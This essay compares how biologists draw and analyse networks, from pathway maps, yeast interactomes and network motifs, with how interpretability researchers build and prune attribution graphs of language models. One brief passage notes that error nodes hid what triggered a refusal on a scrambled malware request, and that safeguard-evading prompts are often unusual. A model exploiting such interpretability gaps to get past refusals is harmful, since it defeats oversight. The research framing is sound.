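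Biologists used the same arrow for many relations. *The Mathematics of Networks* lists four things an arrow from A to B could mean: A makes B more active, A increases the amount of B, A changes B's molecular state, or A moves towards B. One published chart of the cell cycle gave a single symbol eight meanings. *The Process Diagram* discusses a diagram in which an arrow runs from the protein RSK to RSK. The arrow means that RSK moves from the body of the cell into the nucleus, but a reader could easily take it to mean that RSK activates itself.

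The same diagram has two arrows into the protein Raf, from the enzymes PKC and Src. Both arrows mean activation, but they don't show where on Raf each enzyme acts or which acts first. They also don't show whether Raf needs both enzymes or only one, so a biologist can't tell from them whether Raf would still work if a drug blocked Src.

Some network diagrams don't use arrows. In *Ten simple rules to create biological network figures for communication*, Marai, Pinaud and colleagues (2019) recommend arrows for a figure about what proteins do to each other, and plain lines for one about the structure of the network. They illustrate this with two drawings of proteins involved in a brain cancer. The plain lines in the second drawing represent "functional associations", which can include pairs of genes that merely tend to be active together. A reader who takes such a line to mean binding or activation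 may be inferring more than the evidence supports. In *Quick tips for creating effective and impactful biological pathways*, Touré, Le Novère and colleagues (2018) observe that readers often interpret maps using context, prior knowledge and assumptions. Experts may therefore find a map clear because they already know the pathway.

In 1999 Kurt Kohn of the US National Cancer Institute published a map of the cell cycle and DNA repair that used a different kind of line for each kind of interaction. The institute's *How to read the maps* explains that each named molecule appears only once and that a line may end on another line. Kohn could therefore show an enzyme affecting the binding of two proteins rather than just one of the proteins. According to *Challenges for automatically extracting molecular interactions from full-text articles*, the cell-cycle part of the map has 115 molecules and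 203 interactions. Every interaction has a code that leads to Kohn's summary of the evidence, with citations, so readers can check the experiments behind it.

### Lazebnik's radio

The best-known complaint about biologists' diagrams came from Yuri Lazebnik, who studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, and he thought they understood it less as the facts accumulated. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) blamed the language biologists used to describe their results.

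He imagined biologists trying to repair his wife's old transistor radio, which had about a hundred components. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove parts one at a time to see what went wrong. One researcher would discover that the music stops without the antenna and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find radios that play without the antenna but need a different part, and the two camps would argue until somebody found the switch that selects between the two parts.

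In the end the biologists would have a list of all the parts and connections, and would know what happens when each part is missing. They could then replace a part that had burned out. But the radio also has tunable parts. If several were out of tune, the radio wouldn't play, and neither the look of the parts nor their connections would show why.

Lazebnik argued that an engineer could fix a broken radio because engineers use a standard, quantitative language. Every symbol in a circuit diagram has one meaning, and the diagram includes quantities such as the capacitance of each capacitor. He wanted a similar language for biology and hoped it would be as easy to learn as BASIC, which had introduced many people to programming. He thought Kohn's notation and others like it had limited value because they weren't quantitative.

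The comparison favors engineers, because people designed the radio and drew its circuit before anyone had to repair it. Lazebnik admits in a caption that his own radio stayed broken partly because he had lost the diagram. Biologists have no original diagram to recover, and a better notation doesn't supply the missing measurements. Lazebnik argued, however, that a formal description would show biologists what to measure. Biochemists already worked this way. A gap between measured and calculated values could lead them to a new enzyme.

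### A standard for the symbols

In 2005 a group of biochemists, modellers and computer scientists began work on a common standard, the Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN), and they released the first version of its three languages in 2009. The three languages differ in how they describe the same biology, such as the enzyme MEK attaching phosphate groups to the protein ERK at two sites and the drug U0126 blocking MEK.

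A process description (called a process diagram in 2009) shows each form of ERK separately: with no phosphate, with a phosphate at one site or the other, and with both. Its arrows represent the reactions that turn one form into another. *Systems Biology Graphical Notation*, a later specification of this language, defines separate edges for consumption, production, stimulation and inhibition. The method gives signalling arrows some of the precision of metabolic ones, but the diagrams grow quickly, because a protein with ten phosphorylation sites has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible forms.

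An entity relationship diagram includes ERK only once and shows what influences each site, but not the order of events. An activity flow diagram is simpler still, showing that U0126 inhibits MEK and MEK stimulates ERK. Most published signalling diagrams are activity flow diagrams. SBGN's designers advised biologists not to use this kind without a more detailed diagram, because activity flow leaves the chemistry undefined.

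SBGN has the symbols with fixed meanings that Lazebnik had asked for, but not the quantities. Even the thickness of a line has no meaning in SBGN. Modellers keep reaction rates and concentrations in separate files.

### Five databases of one metabolism

Biologists also collected pathways in databases. *Databases and Bioinformatics Tools for the Study of DNA Repair* cites KEGG, one of the earliest of these databases, as an example of hand-drawn maps that cover both metabolism and signalling. Reactome's basic unit is the single reaction, and its curators add new parts of the network step by step.

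Stobbe, Houten and colleagues (2011) tested whether different teams draw the same metabolic arrows, as the arrows' clear meaning might suggest. In *Critical assessment of human metabolic pathway databases*, they compared five databases of human metabolism: KEGG, Reactome, HumanCyc, the Edinburgh Human Metabolic Network (EHMN) and Recon 1. They calculated what share of the databases' combined contents appeared in all five. They counted two reactions as the same if all their substrates and products matched, ignoring electrons, protons and water, which curators often treat differently.

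| Items compared | Total in the five databases | In all five | In only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 3,858 | 13% | 30% |
| Enzyme classes | 1,410 | 18% | 32% |
| Metabolites | 4,679 | 9% | 67% |
| Reactions | 6,968 | 3% | 70% |

Even for the citric acid cycle, which Hans Krebs described in the 1930s, only 5 of 30 reactions appeared in all five databases. The teams drew the boundary of the cycle in different places, which accounted for 14 of the mismatches. They also divided conversions into different numbers of steps, which accounted for 14. For instance, the conversion of citrate to isocitrate is one arrow in Reactome and two in KEGG, which includes the intermediate substance. Six mismatches arose because the teams listed different numbers of alternative substrates. Some mismatches had more than one cause.

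The 3% figure exaggerates the disagreement about biology. It counts only reactions that matched across five databases. When Stobbe and colleagues compared two databases at a time, 11% to 28% of reactions matched. The highest figure was for KEGG and EHMN, and EHMN's makers had started from KEGG. In the databases other than KEGG, 25% to 34% of metabolites had no link to any of the four reference lists of chemicals that the team used, so some identical reactions probably also failed to match because their substances had different names. But limiting the comparison to core metabolism raised the overlap only to 4%.

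An earlier comparison cited by Stobbe and colleagues supports the view that much of the difference between databases comes from their level of detail. Reactions in KEGG and two enzyme databases, BRENDA and ENZYME, overlapped by 21%. The overlap rose to 67% when the researchers kept only BRENDA's main reactions and dropped the variants with alternative substrates.

A difference in detail between two pathway maps can be hard to tell from a real disagreement. Recon 1 has a single arrow for shortening one fatty acid to half its length, a process that takes four rounds of four reactions. Someone who knows the chemistry can see that the arrow summarises sixteen reactions, but Stobbe and colleagues had no automatic way to tell whether two teams had chosen different levels of detail or disagreed about how many steps the cell takes.

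Curators of metabolic maps agree on what an arrow means but still produce different maps, because they must also decide what counts as a separate substance or step. Interpretability researchers face similar decisions about steps, as the chain of Copenhagen features showed. Nodes are also hard to match between graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, although each graph could have had a box labelled "say 'during'".

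### What an edge in an attribution graph means

Attribution graphs are quantitative, as Lazebnik wanted, and every edge measures the same thing, which is how much one feature adds to another's input on one prompt, with attention frozen. The amount can be negative. When an 18-layer test model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features for basketball had positive edges to the answer "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

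The definition leaves out some causes that readers would want to know about. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. But because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show how an attention head found that word. In simpler models, heads do this by attending to a word that came after an earlier "Aunt".

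The graph can also leave out inhibition, because it normally includes only active features. If one feature completely suppresses another, the suppressed feature isn't there to receive an edge. Ameisen and colleagues had to compare prompts with known and unknown names to find the "can't answer" features, because features for familiar names switch them off.

Researchers can instead calculate an edge from the model's weights, by measuring how strongly the vector that one feature writes lines up with the vector that another reads. This "virtual weight" is the same for every prompt, like a connection in a general wiring diagram, but a large one may have no effect in practice. Millions of features share the residual stream, and two that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a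 feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

To reduce interference, they multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

corrected weight = *V* × E[*a*ₛ*a*ₜ] / E[*a*ₜ],

where *V* is the virtual weight, *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ are the activations of the source and target, and E is the average over many texts. The corrected list made much more sense. However, some very small weights became important merely because the features often occurred together. The correction also handles inhibition badly, since a feature that reliably switches another off is seldom active at the same time.

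A third kind of edge comes from patching. The researcher changes the source's activation in the original model, runs the rest of the model and measures how the target changes. Unlike an edge in an attribution graph, the result includes effects that pass through intermediate features. To compare the two approaches, Ameisen and colleagues added up all the paths between pairs of features in the graph, then removed the first feature of each pair from the original model and measured the effect on the second. The two rankings of the pairs had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the graph is a useful guide to patching results but can't replace patching.

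### One pair of features, three answers

An invented example shows how much the three kinds of edge can differ. Suppose a prompt is a question about which state Dallas and Houston are in. A Dallas feature is active on the word "Dallas", a Houston feature on "Houston", and a Texas feature on the last word of the prompt. Assume the transcoders reproduce the MLPs' outputs perfectly, so there are no reconstruction errors.

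The virtual weight from the Dallas feature to the Texas feature is −0.2. This weight would matter if both features were active on the same word, but here they are active on different words, and only attention moves information between words.

One attention head carries the signals from the two cities, and whatever it copies reaches the Texas feature with a weight of 1. The head gives "Dallas" an attention of 0.5 and "Houston" 0.2, and the rest goes to words that contribute nothing. The Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and the Houston feature 5, so the Texas feature's input is

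0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 + 1 = 3.

The attribution edge from Dallas to Texas is therefore +2.

Now a researcher sets the Dallas feature to zero and lets the model recompute its attention. The head had been attending to "Dallas" partly because that feature was active. Without it, the head's attention shifts to "Houston", which receives 0.6. The Texas feature's input is now 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as before, so the patching edge is zero.

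| How the researcher finds the edge | Edge from Dallas to Texas |
|---|---|
| Virtual weight | −0.2 |
| Attribution | +2 |
| Patching, attention recomputed | 0 |
| Patching, attention frozen | +2 |

The last row matters because Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in their patching experiments as well as in their graphs. With attention frozen, removing the Dallas feature lowers the Texas feature's input from 3 to 1, which appears to confirm the attribution edge. But the experiment can't show that the head would have switched to Houston if attention had been free to change.

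All of these numbers are correct. The attribution edge shows where the Texas feature got its input on this prompt. Finding out whether deleting the Dallas feature would change the model's answer requires the patching result with attention recomputed, and the +2 would be badly misleading for that purpose.

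## Why did large interaction networks become unreadable, and did simplifying them help?

Nicholson and Kohn added each arrow to their maps by hand after reading about the experiments behind it. Around 2000, biologists began testing thousands of proteins at once for interactions with each other. The resulting networks were too large to draw by hand, and hardly anyone could read the ones that computers drew.

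### Two screens of the same yeast

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 proteins, and the yeast two-hybrid method made it practical to test nearly all of them against each other for binding. *Where Have All the Interactions Gone?* (Huang, Jedynak and Bader, 2007) describes the method. A transcription factor is a protein that switches genes on, and it needs one part that binds to DNA and another that activates the gene. Researchers attach the first part to one protein, the bait, and the second part to another, the prey. If the bait and prey bind to each other inside a yeast cell, the two parts come together and switch on a gene the cell needs to grow. Most cells whose bait and prey don't bind don't grow. The researchers then sequence DNA from the cells that grow to identify the pairs.

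In 2000 Peter Uetz and colleagues reported 957 putative interactions among 1,004 yeast proteins. A year later Takashi Ito's team published a larger screen. They divided the proteins into 62 pools of baits and 62 pools of preys, with about 96 in each, which reduced the number of tests from 36 million to 3,844 (62 × 62). *A comprehensive two-hybrid analysis to explore the yeast protein interactome* (2001) lists 4,549 interactions among 3,278 proteins, most of which belonged to a single huge network.

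Ito's team had not expected their results to differ so much from Uetz's. Only 9.1% of all the interactions in the two datasets appeared in both. This was partly because the teams had succeeded with different baits, but Cornell (2004), in *A Critical and Integrated View of the Yeast Interactome*, found little agreement even for the 220 baits the datasets shared. Ito's team had 871 interactions for these baits and Uetz's had 430, with 164 in common. Cornell also checked whether the results were symmetrical, since a protein that binds another as bait should also bind it as prey. Where a screen had used both proteins as baits, it found the reverse interaction in 106 cases and did not find it in 2,061.

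Low overlap between two screens has two possible causes. Many of the reported interactions could be false, and two screens would seldom report the same false ones. Each screen could also have missed most of the true interactions, which would be enough by itself to produce the low overlap. If two screens each independently found one in six of the true interactions and reported no false ones, 1/36 of the true interactions would be in both lists and 11/36 would be in at least one. The overlap would then be 1/11, or 9.1%.

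Huang and colleagues separated the two causes by counting how many times each prey turned up with the same bait. Ecologists similarly estimate a population by marking animals, releasing them and counting how many they catch again. The team assumed that a false pair would almost never turn up twice. On this assumption, 25% to 45% of the reported interactions in yeast, worms and flies were false, and the screens had missed 75% (worm) to 90% (fly) of the true ones.

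Later work found the yeast data more reliable than earlier estimates had suggested. *New insights into protein-protein interaction data lead to increased estimates* notes that several early methods had put the share of false interactions at about 50%. Much of the mistrust came from a benchmark that counted every pair of proteins in the same complex as interacting, even though two proteins in a complex may not touch. When another team retested its own yeast screen with different kinds of assay, it estimated that at most 6% of the interactions were false. It also found that Uetz's main screen and the core of Ito's data were of high quality. Huang and colleagues had analysed Ito's full list, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to.

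Retesting can't rule out another kind of error, in which two proteins bind strongly in engineered yeast but never meet in the cell they come from. Huang and colleagues assumed that such cases were rare and counted any reproducible pair as true. An edge in an interactome may therefore connect two proteins that can bind but never do so in the cell.

### The hairball

Databases combined the results of these screens with those of thousands of smaller studies. One database, BioGRID, grew from 157,123 interactions in 2006 to 638,453 in 2013. *Systematic curation of protein and genetic interaction data for computable biology* shows the two versions side by side under the title "Growth of the interaction hairball", with both graphs scaled down to a thirtieth of their size. The totals include both physical and genetic interactions. Two genes interact genetically when changing both has an effect that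 wouldn't be expected from changing each alone, even if their proteins never touch.

In *The edges of understanding*, Lander (2010) called the hairball the icon of systems biology, as the double helix had been for molecular biology. He objected less to the pictures than to the idea that systems biologists mainly collect nodes and edges. In his view, that would just be a faster version of what molecular biologists had always done. Understanding comes when someone replaces the messy data with a simpler model that connects them to other knowledge. For example, biologists might find that cells stop splicing RNA when any one of a set of genes is shut down, and that the proteins those genes encode form one large complex. They would soon think of the complex as a splicing machine. The data alone don't determine this model, because many models fit any set of data.

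Lander also thought that biologists judged models too much by their predictions. He joked that a frog without legs doesn't jump when told to, which is what we would predict if frogs heard with their legs. But the joke is a better argument against weak tests than against prediction, since a frog without legs wouldn't jump whether or not it heard with its legs.

Network scientists also have a ruder name for these pictures, "ridiculograms". *Ridiculograms*, a blog post written as a dialogue, defines the term as a plot of a huge network that is meant to impress by its complexity. The writer vaguely remembers hearing that it was coined by Marc Vidal, one of the two people who supplied the hairball for Lander's article. One speaker in the dialogue defends the plots with a network of 8,507 nodes that shows how patients move between the units of a regional health system. The regions appear as clusters,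 even though nobody told the program to look for clusters. The other speaker asks what a reader should conclude when no clusters appear, since the network might have no structure or the program might have failed to show it.

### Three ways to redraw a network

In *Hive Plots*, Krzywinski (2010) complained that the layout algorithm determines the shape of a hairball. The same network can look quite different in two layouts, so a reader can't compare two networks by eye. His main example is a published drawing of 6,726 human protein interactions. According to its caption, a band of yellow nodes was an artefact of the layout, but a visible separation of red and blue edges was not. Krzywinski lists both as artefacts. If an expert can mix them up with the caption in front of him, other readers have little chance of telling them apart.

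In a hive plot, nodes lie on a few straight axes according to fixed rules. Krzywinski used the method to compare the gene regulatory network of the bacterium *E. coli* with the network of function calls in the Linux operating system. One axis held nodes with only outgoing edges, another those with only incoming edges, and a third those with both. Nodes with more edges lay further along their axis. In ordinary layouts, the only visible difference between the two networks was their size. The hive plots showed that most *E. coli* genes in the network are regulated but do not regulate others, while Linux has many functions that call others and relatively few that are only called.

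A hive plot lets readers compare networks because the same data always give the same picture. However, it shows only the properties the designer chose for the axes. Edges between nodes on the same axis don't appear unless the designer draws that axis twice.

*Combing the hairball with BioFabric* (Longabaugh, 2012) describes a way to draw networks that keeps every edge visible. BioFabric draws each node as a horizontal line and each edge as a vertical line in its own column, so edges never overlap and each new one makes the picture wider. In a human interactome with more than 10,000 nodes and 61,000 edges, groups of proteins with similar partners, such as those of the ribosome, stood out even in the full view. However, paths and cycles are harder to follow than in an ordinary drawing. For a network of about a million edges, Longabaugh conceded that the full view showed little and that computation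 was a better way to find differences than browsing.

The million edges came from tumours of four subtypes of a brain cancer, and each joined two genes whose activity was correlated across patients. The gene *CD44* is unusually active in one subtype but had only six edges there. Longabaugh suggests that its activity was high in nearly all of these patients, so it varied too little to correlate with that of many other genes. BioFabric made it easy to see how few edges *CD44* had, but a reader who assumed that genes with few edges are unimportant would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

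Peixoto (2024), in *Untangling the hairball using statistical inference*, recommends analysing a network before drawing it. Most software uses a force-directed layout, in which edges pull nodes together, all nodes repel each other, and the program adjusts their positions to balance these forces. Peixoto showed that this reveals only groups whose members connect mainly to each other. He made a random graph of 200 white and 200 black nodes in which every edge joined a white node to a black one. The layout didn't separate the colours, even though the pattern was very strong.

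Peixoto's rule is to find groups by statistical inference first, and then add a force that pulls each group's members together. He applied it to links between American political blogs in 2004. The ordinary layout showed a Democratic and a Republican camp. Inference also found smaller groups within each camp, and the new layout showed that a small subset of blogs accounted for most of the links between the camps.

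This guards against patterns that exist only in the drawing. The choice of method matters because some popular ones report strong groups even in completely random networks. Peixoto acknowledges that a different statistical model might reveal other patterns, and that any flat picture of a network distorts it. The inferred groups also depend on the edges in the data. If some edges are false, or if they mix binding with genetic effects, the groups may be statistically sound but not correspond to anything that works together in the cell.

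### Connections that a model never uses

A replacement model has far more edges than any interactome. The 30 million features of the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku have hundreds of trillions of virtual weights between them, and many of the strong ones are interference between features that are never active together. These weights are like pairs of proteins that bind in engineered yeast but never come into contact in their own cell. But a virtual weight contains no measurement error, so recalculating it would give the same number and could not show that it is irrelevant.

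Interpretability researchers can run a neural network on many inputs and record which parts are active together, which was much harder for the yeast biologists to do in their system. The co-activation correction by Ameisen and colleagues relies on such records and sets the weight between two features to zero if they are never active together.

The correction misses inhibition for the same reason. As with *CD44*, the cause is so consistent that it barely shows up in the statistics. Suppose a feature for familiar names has a virtual weight of −5 to a "can't answer" feature and switches it off completely whenever the name feature is active. The two are then never active together, so the corrected weight is −5 × 0 = 0. The connection gets the same score as one that does nothing, even though it keeps the model from refusing to answer. When inhibition is weaker, the target stays slightly active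 and the corrected weight is small but not zero.

Another way to reduce interference is to study only features active on one narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues used the 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. But few tasks have a complete list of prompts, and the resulting graph doesn't show what these features do in texts that don't involve addition.

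### What pruning removes

An attribution graph avoids most interference because it covers one prompt and includes only active features, but it is still too tangled to read until researchers prune it. They set a threshold for the share of the total influence on the output that the remaining nodes must account for. Ameisen and colleagues' full results for the acronym prompt show how the graph grows as this threshold rises.

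| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cut, from 236 nodes to 137, lowers completeness by only 0.04. The cut from 55 nodes to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed. A graph small enough to take in at a glance has therefore lost parts that matter.

Completeness is the share of each node's immediate inputs that doesn't come from errors or pruned nodes. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt through the remaining features.

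An invented example shows why the two scores differ. A token feeds one feature, which feeds a second, which feeds the output. At each step, 80% of the input comes from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.80 because the non-error share is 80% at every step. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51 because a path counts only if it avoids error nodes throughout.

Long paths lower the replacement score much more than completeness. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared a graph from cross-layer transcoders with one from per-layer transcoders, which tend to produce longer paths. The cross-layer graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and the per-layer graph 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. A reader who saw only the completeness scores would think the two graphs explained about the same amount.

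Neither score measures what the method leaves out by freezing attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" was active on the right option. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step depended on which option the attention heads attended to. No error node marks the omission, so a graph like this could score well even though it leaves out the step that most needs explaining.

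### Error nodes and supernodes

Even the best transcoders leave part of the MLP output unexplained, and error nodes represent this remainder. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's largest transcoder and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

In the graph for the scrambled malware request, error nodes hid whatever had triggered the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the prompt was unlike the text they had trained the transcoder on. The failure is also worrying, because people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

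Error nodes improve on the interactomes in one respect, because they show where an attribution graph's transcoders fell short and by how much. When a two-hybrid screen missed an interaction, the map didn't mark the missing edge, so Huang and colleagues had to estimate the losses from how often each pair turned up.

Grouping features into supernodes loses information less visibly. In the Michael Jordan graph, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature into the "Michael Jordan" group although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". This is harmless for a prompt about basketball, but a reader who sees only the label can't know that the group might also be active in a text about company mergers. Grouping also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism is general, because two prompts may activate different members of what looks like the same group.

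The labels can also be wrong. The team labelled addition features by reading texts that activated them, and described one as a feature for sums ending in 5 when it was only for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They were able to correct this mistake by testing the feature on every two-digit sum. No such complete test exists for features related to refusal.

The diagrams most readers see are simpler than the pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure whether the parts in these diagrams are enough to produce the behaviour. They often left out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that detect that the prompt is a maths problem. That is reasonable in a diagram meant to draw attention to the interesting steps, but readers can't tell from it whether the parts shown would produce the answer by themselves.

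### Grouping by machine

Reading a single graph can take an experienced researcher about two hours, so several teams have tried to automate grouping the nodes. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, cluster nodes by their connections. They report circuits of 49 to 347 nodes that kept up to 91% of the full model's accuracy on modular arithmetic. They also acknowledge that people may not be able to interpret circuits of more than several hundred nodes, and that their validation is circular. Removing parts and measuring the damage can't confirm that a circuit contains the right parts if the same test was used to choose them.

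Birardi and Paulo group features by what they respond to. Their program writes four or five variations on the original prompt and records where each feature is most active. On the Dallas prompt alone, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is". Across the variations it was active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so the program labelled it as a feature that promotes "capital". Fixed rules then merge features with the same role and name, and a researcher can check which rule put a feature in its group.

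To test the labels, they tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Austin" to questions about cities in the other 49 states. They suppressed the features labelled for the original city, state or capital, amplified the corresponding ones from the Dallas graph, and counted a success if any combination worked. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 states, compared with 6 for the most influential features, chosen without regard to their labels, and none for random features. The method did less well on some other kinds of question, redirecting 78% of answers about who wrote a book, 42% about who founded a company and 19% about a painter's first name.

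Birardi and Paulo also ran the Austin test with the hand-made groups for Dallas, which succeeded for 38 states. In both cases the features to suppress came from the automatic method, because nobody had grouped the other 49 graphs by hand. Even so, the hand-made diagram, with 21 features, was almost as useful for changing the answer as the automatic one, with 458. Simplifying the graph therefore kept the parts a researcher needs to redirect the answer, but it left out most of the routes by which the model normally reaches it, since only 30% of the influence from prompt to output passes through the hand-made diagram.

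## Does a wiring pattern's frequency show that it has a function?

Biologists can count small patterns in a network diagram even when the whole is too tangled to read. In 2002 Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel began counting patterns of three or four nodes in networks from many fields. They called a pattern a network motif if it occurred much more often than in randomised versions of the same network. Many researchers took a motif's frequency as a sign that evolution had favoured the pattern for its function. Whether this inference is valid depends on how the randomised networks are made.

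### How to find a motif

In *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002) compiled 577 interactions between 116 transcription factors and the operons they regulate. An operon is a group of neighbouring genes that the bacterium copies into a single RNA molecule. Each node in the network is an operon, and each edge runs from an operon that encodes a transcription factor to an operon that the factor regulates.

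The three-node pattern that stood out was the feedforward loop, in which X regulates Z both directly and through Y. In the system that lets *E. coli* feed on the sugar arabinose, X is the transcription factor Crp, Y is the transcription factor AraC, and Z is the araBAD operon. A feedforward loop is coherent if the two routes have the same overall sign. It is incoherent if the signs differ, as when X activates Z directly but also activates a Y that represses Z.

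Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, turned the search into a general method with three steps.

1. Count the patterns. A program goes through every connected set of three nodes and records which of the 13 possible arrangements of directed edges it forms.
2. Randomise the network. The program picks two edges at random and swaps their targets, so that Crp → araC and ArgR → argE become Crp → argE and ArgR → araC. Each node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges. After many swaps the program counts the patterns again, and it repeats the whole procedure to get 1,000 randomised networks.
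3. Compare the counts. The Z score is the observed count minus the mean count in the randomised networks, divided by the standard deviation of those counts.

The *E. coli* network has 40 feedforward loops, and the randomised networks have 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. These figures give

Z = (40 − 7) / 3 = 11.

Milo and colleagues report 10 because they calculated it before rounding the mean and standard deviation. They also found an excess of the same loop in several other networks.

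| Network | Nodes | Edges | Feedforward loops | Loops in randomised networks | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* gene regulation | 424 | 519 | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Yeast gene regulation | 685 | 1,052 | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | 252 | 509 | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| A computer chip (s15850) | 10,383 | 14,240 | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |

The swaps keep each node's number of edges unchanged because a few transcription factors regulate very many operons, and such hubs create some loops by themselves. In their *Supplementary Web material*, Milo and colleagues also require that a motif occur at least four times with entirely separate sets of nodes, and that its count exceed the randomised mean by more than 10%.

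Comparing a network with randomised versions can prevent mistakes. Shen-Orr and colleagues found no feedback loops of two or more operons in their *E. coli* network, but more than 80% of the randomised networks had none either, so the absence may not need a special explanation. The bacterium does have many feedback loops, but they run through interactions between proteins, which this network leaves out.

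However, the counts of different patterns depend on each other. Every feedforward loop contains a chain X → Y → Z. At least in a network without cycles or two-way edges, the number of such chains depends only on how many edges enter and leave each node, which the swaps keep fixed. A randomised network with one more feedforward loop therefore has one fewer chain with no edge between its ends. *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (Fodor and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of −0.999 between the counts of one pair of patterns in randomised *E. coli* networks. So a list of several unusual patterns may repeat the same fact several times.

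### From a count to a function

Shen-Orr and colleagues argued that the high frequency of motifs "suggests that they may have specific functions" in how the network processes information. They supported this with a mathematical model of what a coherent loop could do, and with the observation that 34 of the 40 loops (85%) are coherent, which they took as a sign of functional design. But about 64% of the loops in their randomised networks were also coherent (an average of 4.4 coherent loops and 2.5 incoherent ones), so only the difference between 64% and 85% needs further explanation.

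Milo and colleagues cautioned that motifs might also reflect the constraints under which a network evolved, and that their method would miss patterns that are important but not frequent. For example, the feedback loop between p53 and MDM2 matters to a cell regardless of how many similar loops the cell has.

### Neighbours form triangles

Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004) objected in *Comment on "Network Motifs"* that the edge swaps ignore where the nodes are. A neuron in *C. elegans* is more likely to connect to a nearby neuron than to a distant one, but a swap joins distant neurons as readily as close ones. If A is close to both B and C, then B and C are probably close to each other too, so a network that favours short connections will contain many triangles that its randomised versions lack.

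To demonstrate this, the team placed 900 nodes on a 30 × 30 grid and connected pairs at random, making nearby pairs more likely to be connected. No rule favoured any pattern. They then compared the result with 2,000 randomised networks. The feedforward loop and two four-node patterns that Milo and colleagues had found in the worm all had Z scores above 2.

The Z scores in this experiment are correct, since the grid does contain more loops than its randomised versions. But distance accounts for the loops, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they were selected for their function.

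Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "network motifs"* (2004). A reader on a science forum, in the thread *Coevolution of spatial and synaptic distribution of neurons in C elegans*, summarised their answer as saying that selection also shaped the neurons' positions. If that summary is fair, their reply supports the claim that selection played a role, but not that it favoured the loops. Evolution might have put neurons close together to save on wiring, with the loops arising as a side effect.

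Reigl, Alon and Chklovskii gave a stronger answer in *Search for computational modules in the C. elegans brain*. They argued that if closeness explained the feedforward loops, it should also produce an excess of feedback loops, in which A connects to B, B to C and C back to A. A triangle's three edges can point in eight combinations of directions. Six make a feedforward loop and two make a feedback loop, so random directions would give one feedback loop for every three feedforward loops. But the worm has no excess of feedback loops.

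Distance alone therefore doesn't explain the worm's wiring. But Reigl and colleagues acknowledged that it might when combined with a general flow in one direction, such as from sensory neurons to motor neurons. In the fly brain, by contrast, feedforward loops and three-neuron feedback loops are both more common than in either of two null models, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. Closeness between neurons would produce an excess of both, but other causes could too.

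### One hundred nodes in a row

A graph can contain many feedforward loops when its edges link only nearby nodes and all run in one direction. Suppose 100 nodes stand in a row, and each has an edge to the next two. There are 99 edges to the next node and 98 to the one after that, or 197 in total. Every three consecutive nodes form a feedforward loop, so the graph has 98 of them.

For comparison, place the same number of edges at random, but let them point only forwards along the row. There are 4,950 forward pairs of nodes, so each pair has an edge with probability 197 / 4,950 ≈ 0.04. The row contains 161,700 different sets of three nodes, and a set forms a loop only if all three of its pairs have edges. The expected number of loops is

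161,700 × 0.04³ ≈ 10.

The standard deviation is about 3.2, so the Z score is about 28. This is much higher than the score for *E. coli*, yet the loops have no function. They result from a rule that connects each node to its nearest neighbours in one direction.

Other null models give very different results for the same graph.

| What the randomised graphs keep | Expected loops | Z |
|---|---|---|
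| Number of edges, all pointing forwards | about 10 | about 28 |
| Each node's incoming and outgoing edges, with backward edges allowed | about 2 | about 70 |
| Each node's incoming and outgoing edges, all pointing forwards | exactly 98 | undefined |

Milo and colleagues used the second null model, which gives the highest score because it discards the row's direction as well as its distances. Under the third, no randomisation is possible. Node 2 has one incoming edge, which must come from node 1. Node 3 has two, which must come from nodes 1 and 2. Node 1 then has no outgoing edges left, so the two edges into node 4 must come from nodes 2 and 3, and so on to the end of the row. Every randomised graph is therefore identical to the original, so the standard deviation is zero.

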